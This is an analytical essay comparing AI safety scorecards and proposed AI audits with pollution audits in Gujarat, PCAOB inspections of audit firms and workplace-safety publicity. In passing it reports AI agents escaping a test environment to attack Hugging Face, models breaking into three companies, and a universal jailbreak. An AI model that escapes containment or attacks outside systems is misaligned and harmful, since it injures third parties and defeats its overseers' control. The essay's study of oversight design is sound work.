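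Google had published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 17 April, weeks after releasing the model. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, Nolan (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made at a 2024 summit.

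The criticism was probably only part of the reason Google published the model card. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) had reported on 3 April that Google considered the release "experimental" and already planned to publish the card later. Pressure may have led Google to publish it sooner. Either way, Google changed what it told the public, but there is no sign that it changed the model or how it tests models.

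A company can also say that a promise does not apply. Around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* reports that a spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model".

Some companies that lacked safety frameworks have also published them. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) counted twelve frameworks by March 2025, including a draft from xAI. But leading companies had promised governments at the 2024 Seoul summit that they would write frameworks, and that promise explains the publications better than any scorecard grade does. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions, and the Future of Life Institute notes that American and European legal deadlines were approaching. Scorecards may have influenced the contents, since SaferAI suggests specific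 improvements on every criterion, but the laws are an obvious alternative explanation.

A developer's rise in the rankings can mislead, because it may reflect a decline in others' scores. In December 2025, Meta ranked sixth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), just behind xAI and Z.ai, with a score of 1.10 on a scale where an A is 4.0. By July 2026 it had risen to fourth with a score of 1.32, but it would have taken fourth place without improving, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below 1.10. Over the same period, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03.

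The case that a scorecard caused change is strongest for the Transparency Index, because companies disclosed new information in reports they wrote for it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concluded that the Index, together with other interventions, drives improvements in transparency. In 2025, companies gained almost ten points on average after seeing their initial scores, partly by correcting or clarifying what they had disclosed.

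Wan and colleagues also found that eight of thirteen companies now described how they protect model weights, and credited the Index with prompting some of these disclosures. This finding is not directly comparable with the earlier one about the White House commitments, because only two of the eleven companies that scored zero on weight security there, IBM and Meta, were in the 2025 Index. The new disclosures also don't show whether security improved, since a company may have described protections it already had.

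### Do scorecards reward paperwork?

A company can raise its grade on any of these scorecards just by writing better documents. IBM's score of 95 is an example. The researchers had given companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost every IBM disclosure copied the sample's format. Readers got clear and comparable information, but they learned much less about whether IBM's models were safe.

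One grader wrote that Anthropic's retreat in February from its promise to pause development had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from C+ in December to B- in July, and its overall score barely moved, from 2.67 to 2.66. The graders credited its detailed thresholds, responsible officer and outside reviews of its risk reports. The new framework may be better on balance, but someone who looked only at the grade would not have guessed that Anthropic had withdrawn such an important promise.

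The graders found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on this finding, so a scorecard's text can draw attention to a problem that its grades hide.

Scorecards also miss failures that no company has written down. OpenAI led the risk assessment domain in July 2026, the month its agents attacked Hugging Face. The graders considered evidence only up to 3 June, so they could not have included the attack. But a later deadline would not have let them examine the test environment the agents escaped from. Anthropic ranked first overall when it did not know that its models had broken into three companies.

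The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that when it grades companies, it cannot verify individual claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does, and that they score the presence of commitments, not their quality.

They reply that written commitments are still worth grading. An explicit limit on risk makes it easier to see when a company weakens its standards, and one company's commitment is evidence against a rival's claim that the same measure is impractical. Wang and colleagues write that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. The AI Safety Index also includes some outcomes, such as benchmark results and safety incidents. Documented harms lowered the grades of companies whose models had done well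 on the benchmarks.

This reply is convincing when a company has published nothing. Without OpenAI's framework, the Midas Project would have had no standard to cite in its complaint under SB 53. The reply is less convincing once a company has a polished framework, because a scorecard gives the company little reason to check that staff follow the framework.

Suppose a bad grade costs a company $5 million in lost business. Every grader will notice a missing framework, so the company gains by spending $1 million to write one. But if graders have only a 2% chance of noticing a flaw in how it monitors its agents, the expected loss from that flaw is $100,000, and a company that cared only about its grade would not spend $20 million to fix it.

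Customers should be careful about using the grades to choose a supplier. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production. Graders could make the scores more informative by reserving full credit for practices that an independent assessor has checked. The Future of Life Institute's survey already asks about companies' financial and governance ties to their outside evaluators. The institute's graders found that almost no company had secured a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, so few would earn full credit now.

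## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Working with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of the factories. They then measured what the auditors reported and what the factories emitted. The other factories served as a comparison group, which is missing for AI developers.

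### Readings just below the limit

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because people thought the regulator's own inspections were failing. Every year, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory paid the auditor, but the system had several safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

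Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

To see how inaccurate the reports were, the researchers hired engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants again at the same places. For particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73% of factories were between 75% and 100% of the limit and that 7% were over it. In these "back-checks", only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

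The audits' cluster of readings just under the limit suggests cheating because the back-checks did not show it. The cluster would have appeared in both if factories had cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, or if the regulator had set the limit where most factories could meet it. Auditors also missed some very clean factories, perhaps because it was cheaper to report a figure just under the limit than to measure a very low one. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the back-checks.

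### The experiment

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all eligible factories in the regulator's Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a reformed system and left 240 in the old one.

In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning to check their accuracy. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

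The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, from about 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. The standard error was 4 points, so the true effect was very likely between 15 and 31 points. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while only 14% of back-check readings fell in that range.

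Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system, so the reform did not succeed just by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, with a standard error of 0.10. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in wastewater, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at factories whose wastewater received no further treatment. The average in the back-checks was 191, and the legal limit was 30.

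The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on false reports. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in pollution runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, so the true effect could be very small. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the researchers found no clear effect on air pollution. Part of the estimated reduction also came from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, with a standard error of 0.06. However, they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations.

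### Which factories cut pollution

Under the old system, 57% of pollution readings met the legal limit. The share was about 3 percentage points higher under the reformed system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, many of which polluted less but still exceeded the limit.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found a factory less than 50% over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when pollution was above ten times the limit. The threats were credible because the regulator had disconnected about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. An honest report was therefore unlikely to bring a serious penalty unless the factory was far over the limit, in which case it could lead to closure. In terms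 of the p × r × L rule, the reform raised the chance that an auditor would find and report a violation, but L was large only for the worst polluters.

Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the factories in each group submitted no audit report, even though the regulator could close them for this. Among the factories that submitted reports, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers took this as a sign that especially dirty factories in the old system were staying out of the audits, much as a company could leave METR's pilot. Their final survey also measured pollution at factories that had not submitted reports.

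### What a package can show

Every factory in the reformed system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and some might not work alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks.

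When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend (standard error 0.09). This is fairly persuasive evidence that the bonus itself had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise it, and something else could have changed at the same time. There is a weaker hint that the back-checks also had an effect. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at factories in the old system too, perhaps because they realised that checks were possible there.

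The experiment combined independence with close supervision and nearly double the usual pay, so it does not show that independence alone would have been enough. Its result may therefore not apply to METR's November assessment. METR took no fee from Anthropic for that work, but no second team with the same access repeated it.

The researchers tentatively estimated the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. The International Growth Centre, which helped fund the study, reports in *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* that the regulator issued guidelines in January 2015 with random assignment, fixed fees and random checks. It is less clear whether the gains lasted. The experiment covered only two years, and the researchers warned that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude.

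### More inspections and better data

The same team also tested the simpler idea of sending the regulator's inspectors more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The factories' compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator did not impose costly penalties more often.

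The researchers blamed poor targeting. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) had estimated in the working paper that an inspection in the experimental group cost a factory about half as much as a normal one, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

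The regulator targeted its visits usefully despite having poor information about pollution. This is a reason to let an AI assessor investigate its suspicions, as METR can within its agreed scope at OpenAI, instead of only adding scheduled tests.

Better information did not reduce pollution by itself either. *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan, 2023) describes a later randomised trial in Surat, in which factories installed devices that continuously measured their smoke and sent the data to the regulator. At one factory, emissions appeared to fall only while inspectors were taking a sample. But particulate readings at factories with the devices were only 19 milligrams per cubic metre lower than at the others, with a standard error of 29.

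Average readings fell from 338 to 185 during the trial, and they fell in both groups. Sudarshan notes that without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited the devices. The regulator sent text messages and letters to factories with high readings, but it was no more likely to send a legal notice to a factory with a device than to one without. If the factories understood this, they had little reason to spend money on cutting emissions.

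In 2019, Surat began using data from the devices to run an emissions market, which put a price on pollution by capping total particulate emissions and letting factories trade permits. Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* reports that a randomised trial found a 20 to 30% reduction in emissions. The contrast suggests that the data mattered once the readings had a financial cost, although a market changes more than the penalty for a bad reading.

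### Star ratings in Maharashtra

None of these experiments tested the effect of telling the public, but a trial in Maharashtra, a neighbouring state, was supposed to. In June 2017 the state began rating large factories on their emissions, from one star for the dirtiest to five for the cleanest. EPIC India's *Information Disclosure to Improve Environmental Regulation* describes it as India's first compulsory rating scheme to use legally actionable government tests.

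The state had a lot of pollution to disclose. *The Solvable Challenge of Air Pollution in India* (Greenstone, Harish and colleagues, 2018) found that more than half of roughly 13,200 official readings since 2012 were over the limit. The Times of India's *Power plants get 5-star rating in state pollution study* (2018) reported that 29 of 50 rated factories in the Mumbai region got only one or two stars.

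The trial was well designed to separate the effects of publicity from those of feedback. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Clearing the Air* (2017), the first phase covered 198 factories. The researchers planned to publish the ratings of 79, send another 40 their ratings privately, and leave 79 as a control group. Public pressure would be the likely cause if only the published ratings reduced pollution, but if private ratings worked equally well, factories might just have needed to know how they compared with others.

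The researchers planned to finish by the end of 2018 but do not appear to have published any results. J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India*, which describes a sample of 700 factories, lists the results as "forthcoming". *Strengthening Environmental Regulations Through Transparency* (Sudarshan, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports that Maharashtra had enrolled more than 400 factories and that Odisha and Jharkhand had started similar schemes, but gives no effect on pollution. Two more states therefore adopted the idea without published evidence from the trial that it works, although the missing results do not mean that publicity failed.

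An earlier Indian scheme, which publicly rated the country's largest pulp and paper plants, offers weaker evidence. *Does Disclosure Reduce Pollution?* (2011) found that pollution fell significantly among dirty plants but not among cleaner ones. The study was not a randomised trial, and dirty plants had the most room to improve, so some of them might have cut pollution without the ratings.

### What carries over to AI

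Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but they believe every market for outside audits has the same conflict of interest. The audited company hired its own auditor in every market they knew of. The payment reform may be the easiest part to copy, and several proposals for auditing AI developers address it.

The checks on accuracy would be much harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second team could repeat a measurement within a couple of weeks at modest cost. There is no agreed unit for the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, and developers mostly set their own thresholds. Repeating METR's November assessment of Anthropic would take months of staff time, and another team might reach a different judgement even if neither had made an identifiable mistake.

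Waiting to see what happens would not settle such a disagreement. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. The first estimate implies a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second a 99.9% chance. A decade without one would barely help show which estimate was more accurate, so nobody could pay a bonus for accuracy.

The small number of AI developers also makes false reports harder to detect. The false readings in Gujarat stood out because so many of them fell just below the same limit. Anthropic's private indicator of 1.97, against a warning threshold of 2, would look suspicious among a hundred similar figures, but one figure is not enough to show a pattern. Random checks also work better on people who file many reports. If each reading has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents twenty readings has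 a 99% chance of having at least one of them checked, while an assessor who slants a single conclusion has only a 20% chance of having it checked.

Some parts of an AI assessment can be checked by repeating them, as a pollution reading can. A second team could rerun a benchmark, recount the responses to a staff survey, or try again to break a safeguard that a developer says it has fixed. Random checks of this kind could catch careless or dishonest testing, but they could not confirm an assessor's conclusion that the remaining risk is low.

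## Inspections of audit firms in the United States

In the United States, inspectors from a public body check the auditors of listed companies by reviewing the auditors' files, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the pollution auditors' measurements. The inspectors' criticisms of how an audit firm runs itself stay confidential for a year, and become public only if the firm hasn't dealt with them by then.

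The system dates from the collapse of Enron, an energy company that hid debts from investors while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, which had previously reviewed one another. But Congress kept the auditee-pays model, in which listed companies choose and pay their own auditors. "You have to keep your client happy," the accounting researcher Nathan Lundstrom said in the University of Kansas's *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020).

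Audit firms cannot choose their inspector, and they can avoid inspection only by giving up their listed clients. CFO Dive reports that public companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB through a fee. The PCAOB's own position is less secure, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints its members, approves its budget and can overturn its findings.

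### What the inspectors look at

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. It currently inspects six firms annually. Aobdia, an accounting researcher, writes that the inspectors are experienced former auditors who spend about a week on each audit they select. They read the audit team's working papers, interview its members and focus on areas where a serious misstatement is more likely or deficiencies recur.

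Inspectors do not redo the audit. The most serious kind of finding, known as Part I.A, means the auditor signed off on the accounts or the company's financial controls without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct.

Part I of the report covers individual audits and is public from the start, but it does not name the companies whose audits were deficient. PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* traces this omission to a decision in the board's early days. Part II covers the firm's system of quality control, including its training, supervision and leadership, and is confidential at first.

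The PCAOB does not choose audits at random, so a firm's deficiency rate does not show how often deficiencies occur across all its audits. The PCAOB warns that an inspection report is not a "balanced report card".

### Twelve months to satisfy the board

The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, forbids publishing a criticism of a firm's quality control if the firm addresses it "to the satisfaction of the Board" within twelve months. PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains the procedure. The firm submits evidence of what it has done, and the largest firms are expected to share a plan within 60 days. Inspection staff then make a recommendation on each criticism, and the board decides. If the board decides against the firm, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the original criticism.

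The staff ask whether the firm actually changed something and whether the change addresses the criticism, is well designed, was in operation by the deadline, and works or probably will. For example, a firm criticised for how it audits estimates may fail if it improves only its work on inventory. Training alone, or a new tool that auditors are free to ignore, may not be enough to address a recurring criticism.

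The standard is less demanding than these questions suggest, because the board looks for good faith and "reasonable progress". A firm can therefore keep a criticism secret before it has finished fixing the problem. Strong efforts can count in its favour even if later inspections find the same deficiency. A criticism can also be published although the firm has since fixed the problem. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains that publication reflects the board's judgement of the firm's efforts during those twelve months, not of what it did afterwards.

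The PCAOB issued that statement in October 2011, when it published criticisms of Deloitte. *PCAOB Releases a Part II Inspection Report for a Big 4 Auditor* (2011) calls this the first such release about one of the Big Four, the largest audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Unseals Deloitte Criticisms*, inspectors found that audit teams too often accepted the views of a client's management as evidence, and suspected that the firm's culture tolerated this. Deloitte replied that it had complete confidence in the quality of its audits and was investing in improvements.

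The criticisms came from a 2008 report, so the twelve months had ended at least 21 months before publication. Such delays were common. *No news is bad news*, a study of the annually inspected firms from 2007 to 2015, found that Part II reports came out one to four years later than expected.

Delaying a penalty makes it less costly to the firm. A firm that discounts future losses at 10% a year would count a $30 million loss as about $27 million today if it were one year away, and about $20 million if it were four years away. The firm would gain by spending $25 million on a repair to avoid the earlier loss, but not the later one.

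### Does inspection improve audits?

The best evidence comes from foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB oversees these auditors, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. He found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began.

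The results are encouraging because auditors under pressure to please a client have a reason to leave out these warnings. But the countries that admitted inspectors chose to do so, and may have been changing in other ways.

In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) used differences in when inspections began for different companies. They found that investors reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once the new oversight applied, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Nemit Shroff (2020) found that foreign companies raised more outside finance and invested more after the PCAOB inspected their auditors. Investment depends on many things besides the audit, so this is less direct evidence about audit quality.

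*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, gives reasons why an inspection might not change anything. Auditors interviewed in earlier research tended to see bad findings as differences of professional judgement. Inspectors also do not choose audits at random, so a firm can dismiss a finding as specific to one client.

DeFond and Lennox nevertheless found an effect in the version they published in 2017. They compared firms with one another and each firm with itself over time. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls (a company's own checks on its accounts), the firm later issued more adverse opinions on clients' controls. It issued more of these opinions to clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so auditors were not failing more clients just to look strict. Audit fees also rose, which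 fits with firms doing more work.

None of these studies was a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat. The inspections also came with a public Part I report, so the studies cannot show that entirely confidential inspections would have worked as well.

### Does publication hurt?

The evidence on naming audit firms is weaker. As DeFond and Lennox note, Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that American auditors did not lose significant market share after unfavourable inspection reports. This may be because the public reports are hard to use. Peer reviewers used to give each firm an overall verdict, whereas the PCAOB publishes individual deficiencies and initially withholds its criticisms of the firm as a whole.

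Those hidden criticisms contain useful information. Using PCAOB data on the largest firms, Aobdia found in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies* that firms with more quality-control deficiencies did worse audits. Audits also took more hours when the deficiencies were in the firm's organisation, such as its leadership or audit methods.

Albert Nagy found in 2014 that audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB published Part II of their inspection reports. But Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, found no evidence of a reaction to the release after accounting for the change in each firm's market share the year before. Firms criticized for their audit work had already lost market share after Part I came out, and firms criticized for their management had lost it after their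 twelve months to fix the problems ended but before Part II was published.

Clients apparently knew about the confidential findings before their official release. The rules allow an audit firm to share these findings with its clients' audit committees (the directors who oversee the audit). Nagy's result may therefore show clients reacting to the findings themselves rather than to their release. If so, disclosure to a few well-placed customers with the right to ask questions can matter more than publication.

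Small firms seem more exposed. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 published reports on firms inspected every three years and found that the number of published deficiencies affected firms' decisions to deregister. If the weakest auditors leave the market, average quality can rise even if no firm improves.

Large companies have fewer auditors to choose from. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market's value, and a multinational that leaves one of these firms usually has three realistic alternatives, some of which may be ineligible because they sell it other services. Still, researchers found that after the PCAOB publicly censured Deloitte in 2007, in a disciplinary case separate from the later release, the firm kept fewer clients and attracted fewer new ones, and its fees grew more slowly. They found little or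 no evidence that its audits differed in quality from those of the other Big Four firms, either before the censure or in the three years after it.

In addition to possibly losing clients, an audit firm becomes more exposed to lawsuits when its inspection findings are published, according to Lundstrom's research, reported by the University of Kansas.

All the research on published criticisms covers firms that failed to satisfy the PCAOB, but the threat of publication may have mainly affected firms that succeeded. Nobody outside the PCAOB can see what those firms fixed, or whether they would have fixed it anyway. There is fairly good evidence that inspection improves audits, but not that publication improves them much further.

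### The stolen inspection lists

KPMG had been doing badly in inspections when, in 2015, it hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential information with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. Over the next two years, KPMG received more information from inside the PCAOB, some of it from an employee who hoped to work at the firm. To improve the inspection results, KPMG staff used the lists to go back over the selected audits and improve the working papers before the inspectors arrived.

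The scheme came to light in early 2017 after a KPMG partner who had received a warning reported it. KPMG dismissed several senior people, including the head of its American audit practice. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC over the leak and separate cheating by staff on training exams.

If an audit firm learns in advance which audits will be inspected, the results can be misleading even if every inspector is honest. Suppose 200 of a firm's 1,000 audits are deficient, and an inspector examines a representative sample of 50. The inspector should find about ten deficient audits, or 20%. If the firm sees the list and repairs eight of those ten, the inspector will report a rate of 4% and the public will see a large improvement, although the true rate has fallen only to 19.2%.

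Auditors who know which audits will be inspected adjust their effort, even when they haven't stolen that information. Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that large firms' own internal inspections are often predictable, and that audit teams concentrate their effort on the audits that will be inspected.

Clients' reaction to the scandal was limited. *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, identified the affected clients from criminal trial transcripts. Those clients left KPMG at a higher rate, but its wider client base did not.

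The PCAOB had legal powers, funding that KPMG did not control and no contract with KPMG, but it still recruited from the profession it inspected, and its staff could hope for jobs at the firms they inspected. Inspectors need auditing experience, so a ban on hiring former auditors would have made them less competent. It would have been more practical to restrict access to the lists of audits to be inspected, make staff wait before joining firms they had inspected, and choose some audits at the last minute. AI assessors face the same difficulty, since a developer that knows in advance which logs or training runs they will check could tidy up those and neglect the rest.

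### The PCAOB in 2026

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published its latest reports on the six largest firms. At the Big Four, inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions these figures, estimating a 1 in 14,000 chance that the Big Four's latest improvement was random variation. If the recent trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The analysis suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

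The results are too unlikely to be luck, but a change in which audits the inspectors picked could explain them. The audits may also have improved, since results had been getting better for two years, and the firms may have invested heavily after earlier criticism. The law that protects confidential findings also prevents outsiders from checking whether someone removed them. Audit committees could ask their auditors for the draft reports, and Congress could probably demand an explanation.

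The PCAOB's political position makes the suspicion reasonable. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate dropped that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Demetrios Logothetis became chairman in February 2026, and Kyle Hauptman joined the board in August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*). The law firm King & Spalding published advice in July on how audit firms can contest findings before the board and then the SEC, and suggested there had never been a better time to try.

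The PCAOB's budget also fell by 9.4% in 2026, to $362.1 million. The SEC's chairman called the cut "an initial step" in returning the PCAOB to its core mission (Atkins, 2026, *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*). The SEC also cut the PCAOB chairman's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. In November 2026 the board approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be 12% less than in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Ellis, in Canadian Accountant, cites a Financial Times report that the PCAOB will substantially reduce its inspection staff, which numbered about 500 in December 2025.

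Enforcement has slowed as well. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counted 37 actions in 2025. The board finalised 31 of them before the previous chair, Erica Williams, left.

Logothetis wants inspectors to pay more attention to firms' quality control, as well as checking individual audits. In the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, he argues that audit failures often start with poor training, supervision or leadership. He hopes to pilot the new inspections in 2027 and introduce them fully in 2028. Focusing more on quality control makes sense given Aobdia's findings. But criticisms of quality control are the ones that stay confidential for at least a year, so the public may see little of what the new inspections find.

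Some other plans would make the PCAOB rely more on the firms. Logothetis has proposed using firms' internal assessments to help decide what to inspect, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could direct inspectors to risky audits, but it would also let a firm influence what they inspect. The board has also proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

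### A deadline for AI developers

Some proposals for auditing AI developers would create a body like the PCAOB. The twelve-month rule, which keeps a quality control deficiency unpublished if the firm fixes it in time, is probably the most interesting part to copy. If a regulator publishes a deficiency immediately, the company gets bad press whether or not it fixes the problem, but under this rule it can avoid the bad press by fixing it. The rule would also keep the details of a flawed safeguard unpublished as long as the developer fixes it.

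The drawback is that a company may wait to fix a flaw until an inspector finds it. Suppose a flaw would cost $20 million to fix and an inspector has an even chance of finding it. If the company can always avoid publicity by fixing the flaw afterwards, waiting costs it $10 million on average, so it waits. If discovery meant immediate publicity and $50 million in lost business, waiting would cost at least $25 million on average, so the company would do better to fix the flaw first. The PCAOB partly avoids this problem by publishing deficiencies in individual audits at once and demanding more when a criticism recurs. An AI regulator could publish serious incidents promptly and delay publication only for weaknesses in a developer's internal processes, to give the developer time to fix them.

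The rule also needs a standard for inspectors to judge against. PCAOB inspectors apply detailed auditing standards, and auditors still dispute the inspectors' judgements. AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, so an inspector could start with questions that have fairly definite answers, such as whether staff followed the framework or whether the company monitors all of its internal agents.

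An inspector also needs a legal right of access. The PCAOB can discipline a firm that refuses to cooperate, whereas OpenAI is free to refuse Transluce's requests for more access. Europe's AI Office already has such legal powers, but California's Office of Emergency Services does not.

The hardest part would be deciding when a flaw counts as fixed. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, never verified OpenAI's fix for the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. A regulator could not accept "reasonable progress" on such a flaw, because users could exploit it in the meantime. But showing that one attack no longer works does not prove that a slightly different one would fail. The regulator could agree on a test in advance. For instance, a fix might pass if a team as skilled as the institute's could not break the safeguards in 60 hours, ten times as long as the institute first needed.

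Twelve months is also far too long for AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by June METR was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could retire the model before the deadline and declare the problem solved. Criticisms should therefore apply to the company's practices, as the PCAOB's quality-control criticisms do, and developers should have weeks to fix a dangerous flaw.

Publication is riskier in AI than in auditing. Publishing the finding that Deloitte trusted its clients' managers too much did little, if anything, to help people commit fraud. But a working method for getting around a model's safeguards is most dangerous while the flaw is unfixed, which is when the rule would require publication. The regulator would have to name the company and describe how serious the failure was without explaining how to exploit it.

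Even then, the threat of publicity might be too weak. There are only a few leading AI developers, and customers who have built products around one company's models may be as slow to leave as the Big Four's largest clients. Bank supervisors, who keep most of their findings confidential, can order a bank to make changes. An AI regulator would probably need a similar power for cases where a developer decides to accept the publicity.

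## Publishing safety failings at workplaces, restaurants and hospitals

Research on audit firms has not settled whether publishing an organisation's failings leads it to improve. There is better evidence on workplaces, mines, restaurants and hospitals, because public bodies have long recorded the violations, injuries, illnesses and deaths that disclosure should reduce.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

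The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in 29 American states. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts managed to inspect less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces that had to follow the rules. In 2009, OSHA began systematically sending press releases about the worst offenders to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, its head at the time, called this "regulation by shaming".

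OSHA's regional offices were supposed to issue a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this threshold to measure the publicity's effect. An employer with $41,000 in penalties is probably not very different from one with $39,000. If the first gets a press release and the second doesn't, and the first one's neighbours then become safer than the second one's, the publicity is the likely cause. Comparing all the publicised workplaces with all the others would have been misleading, because the publicised ones were much more dangerous and dangerous workplaces may cluster in the same areas.

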